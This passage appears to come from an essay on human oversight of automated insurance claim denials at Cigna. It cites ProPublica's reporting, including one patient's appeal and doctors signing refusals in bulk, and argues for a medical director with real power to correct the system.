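The experience of Nick van Terheyden, one of the patients in ProPublica's report, supports keeping an outside professional who can correct a refusal. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, even though it had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The process took seven months. This one case doesn't show how often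 outside review helps.

A professional also has obligations beyond those to an employer and can lose a licence for neglecting them, which gives them a reason to object to a harmful policy that a program would simply carry out. That reason may not be strong enough. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed the refusals anyway, and the company sent them monthly scorecards of how many they had cleared. In an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group, a former medical director described similar pressure over refusals that nurses had prepared. Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

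Elish and Green both object to giving people responsibility without control, so their arguments are compatible with keeping a professional who has enough control. In one case ProPublica reported, a Cigna doctor signed about 60,000 refusals in a month. A medical director who examined a sample of decisions, heard appeals and could change the criteria or suspend the system would have far more influence over what happened to patients. The company would still have to share the blame for failures, particularly if it set the criteria or punished the director for slowing the work down.
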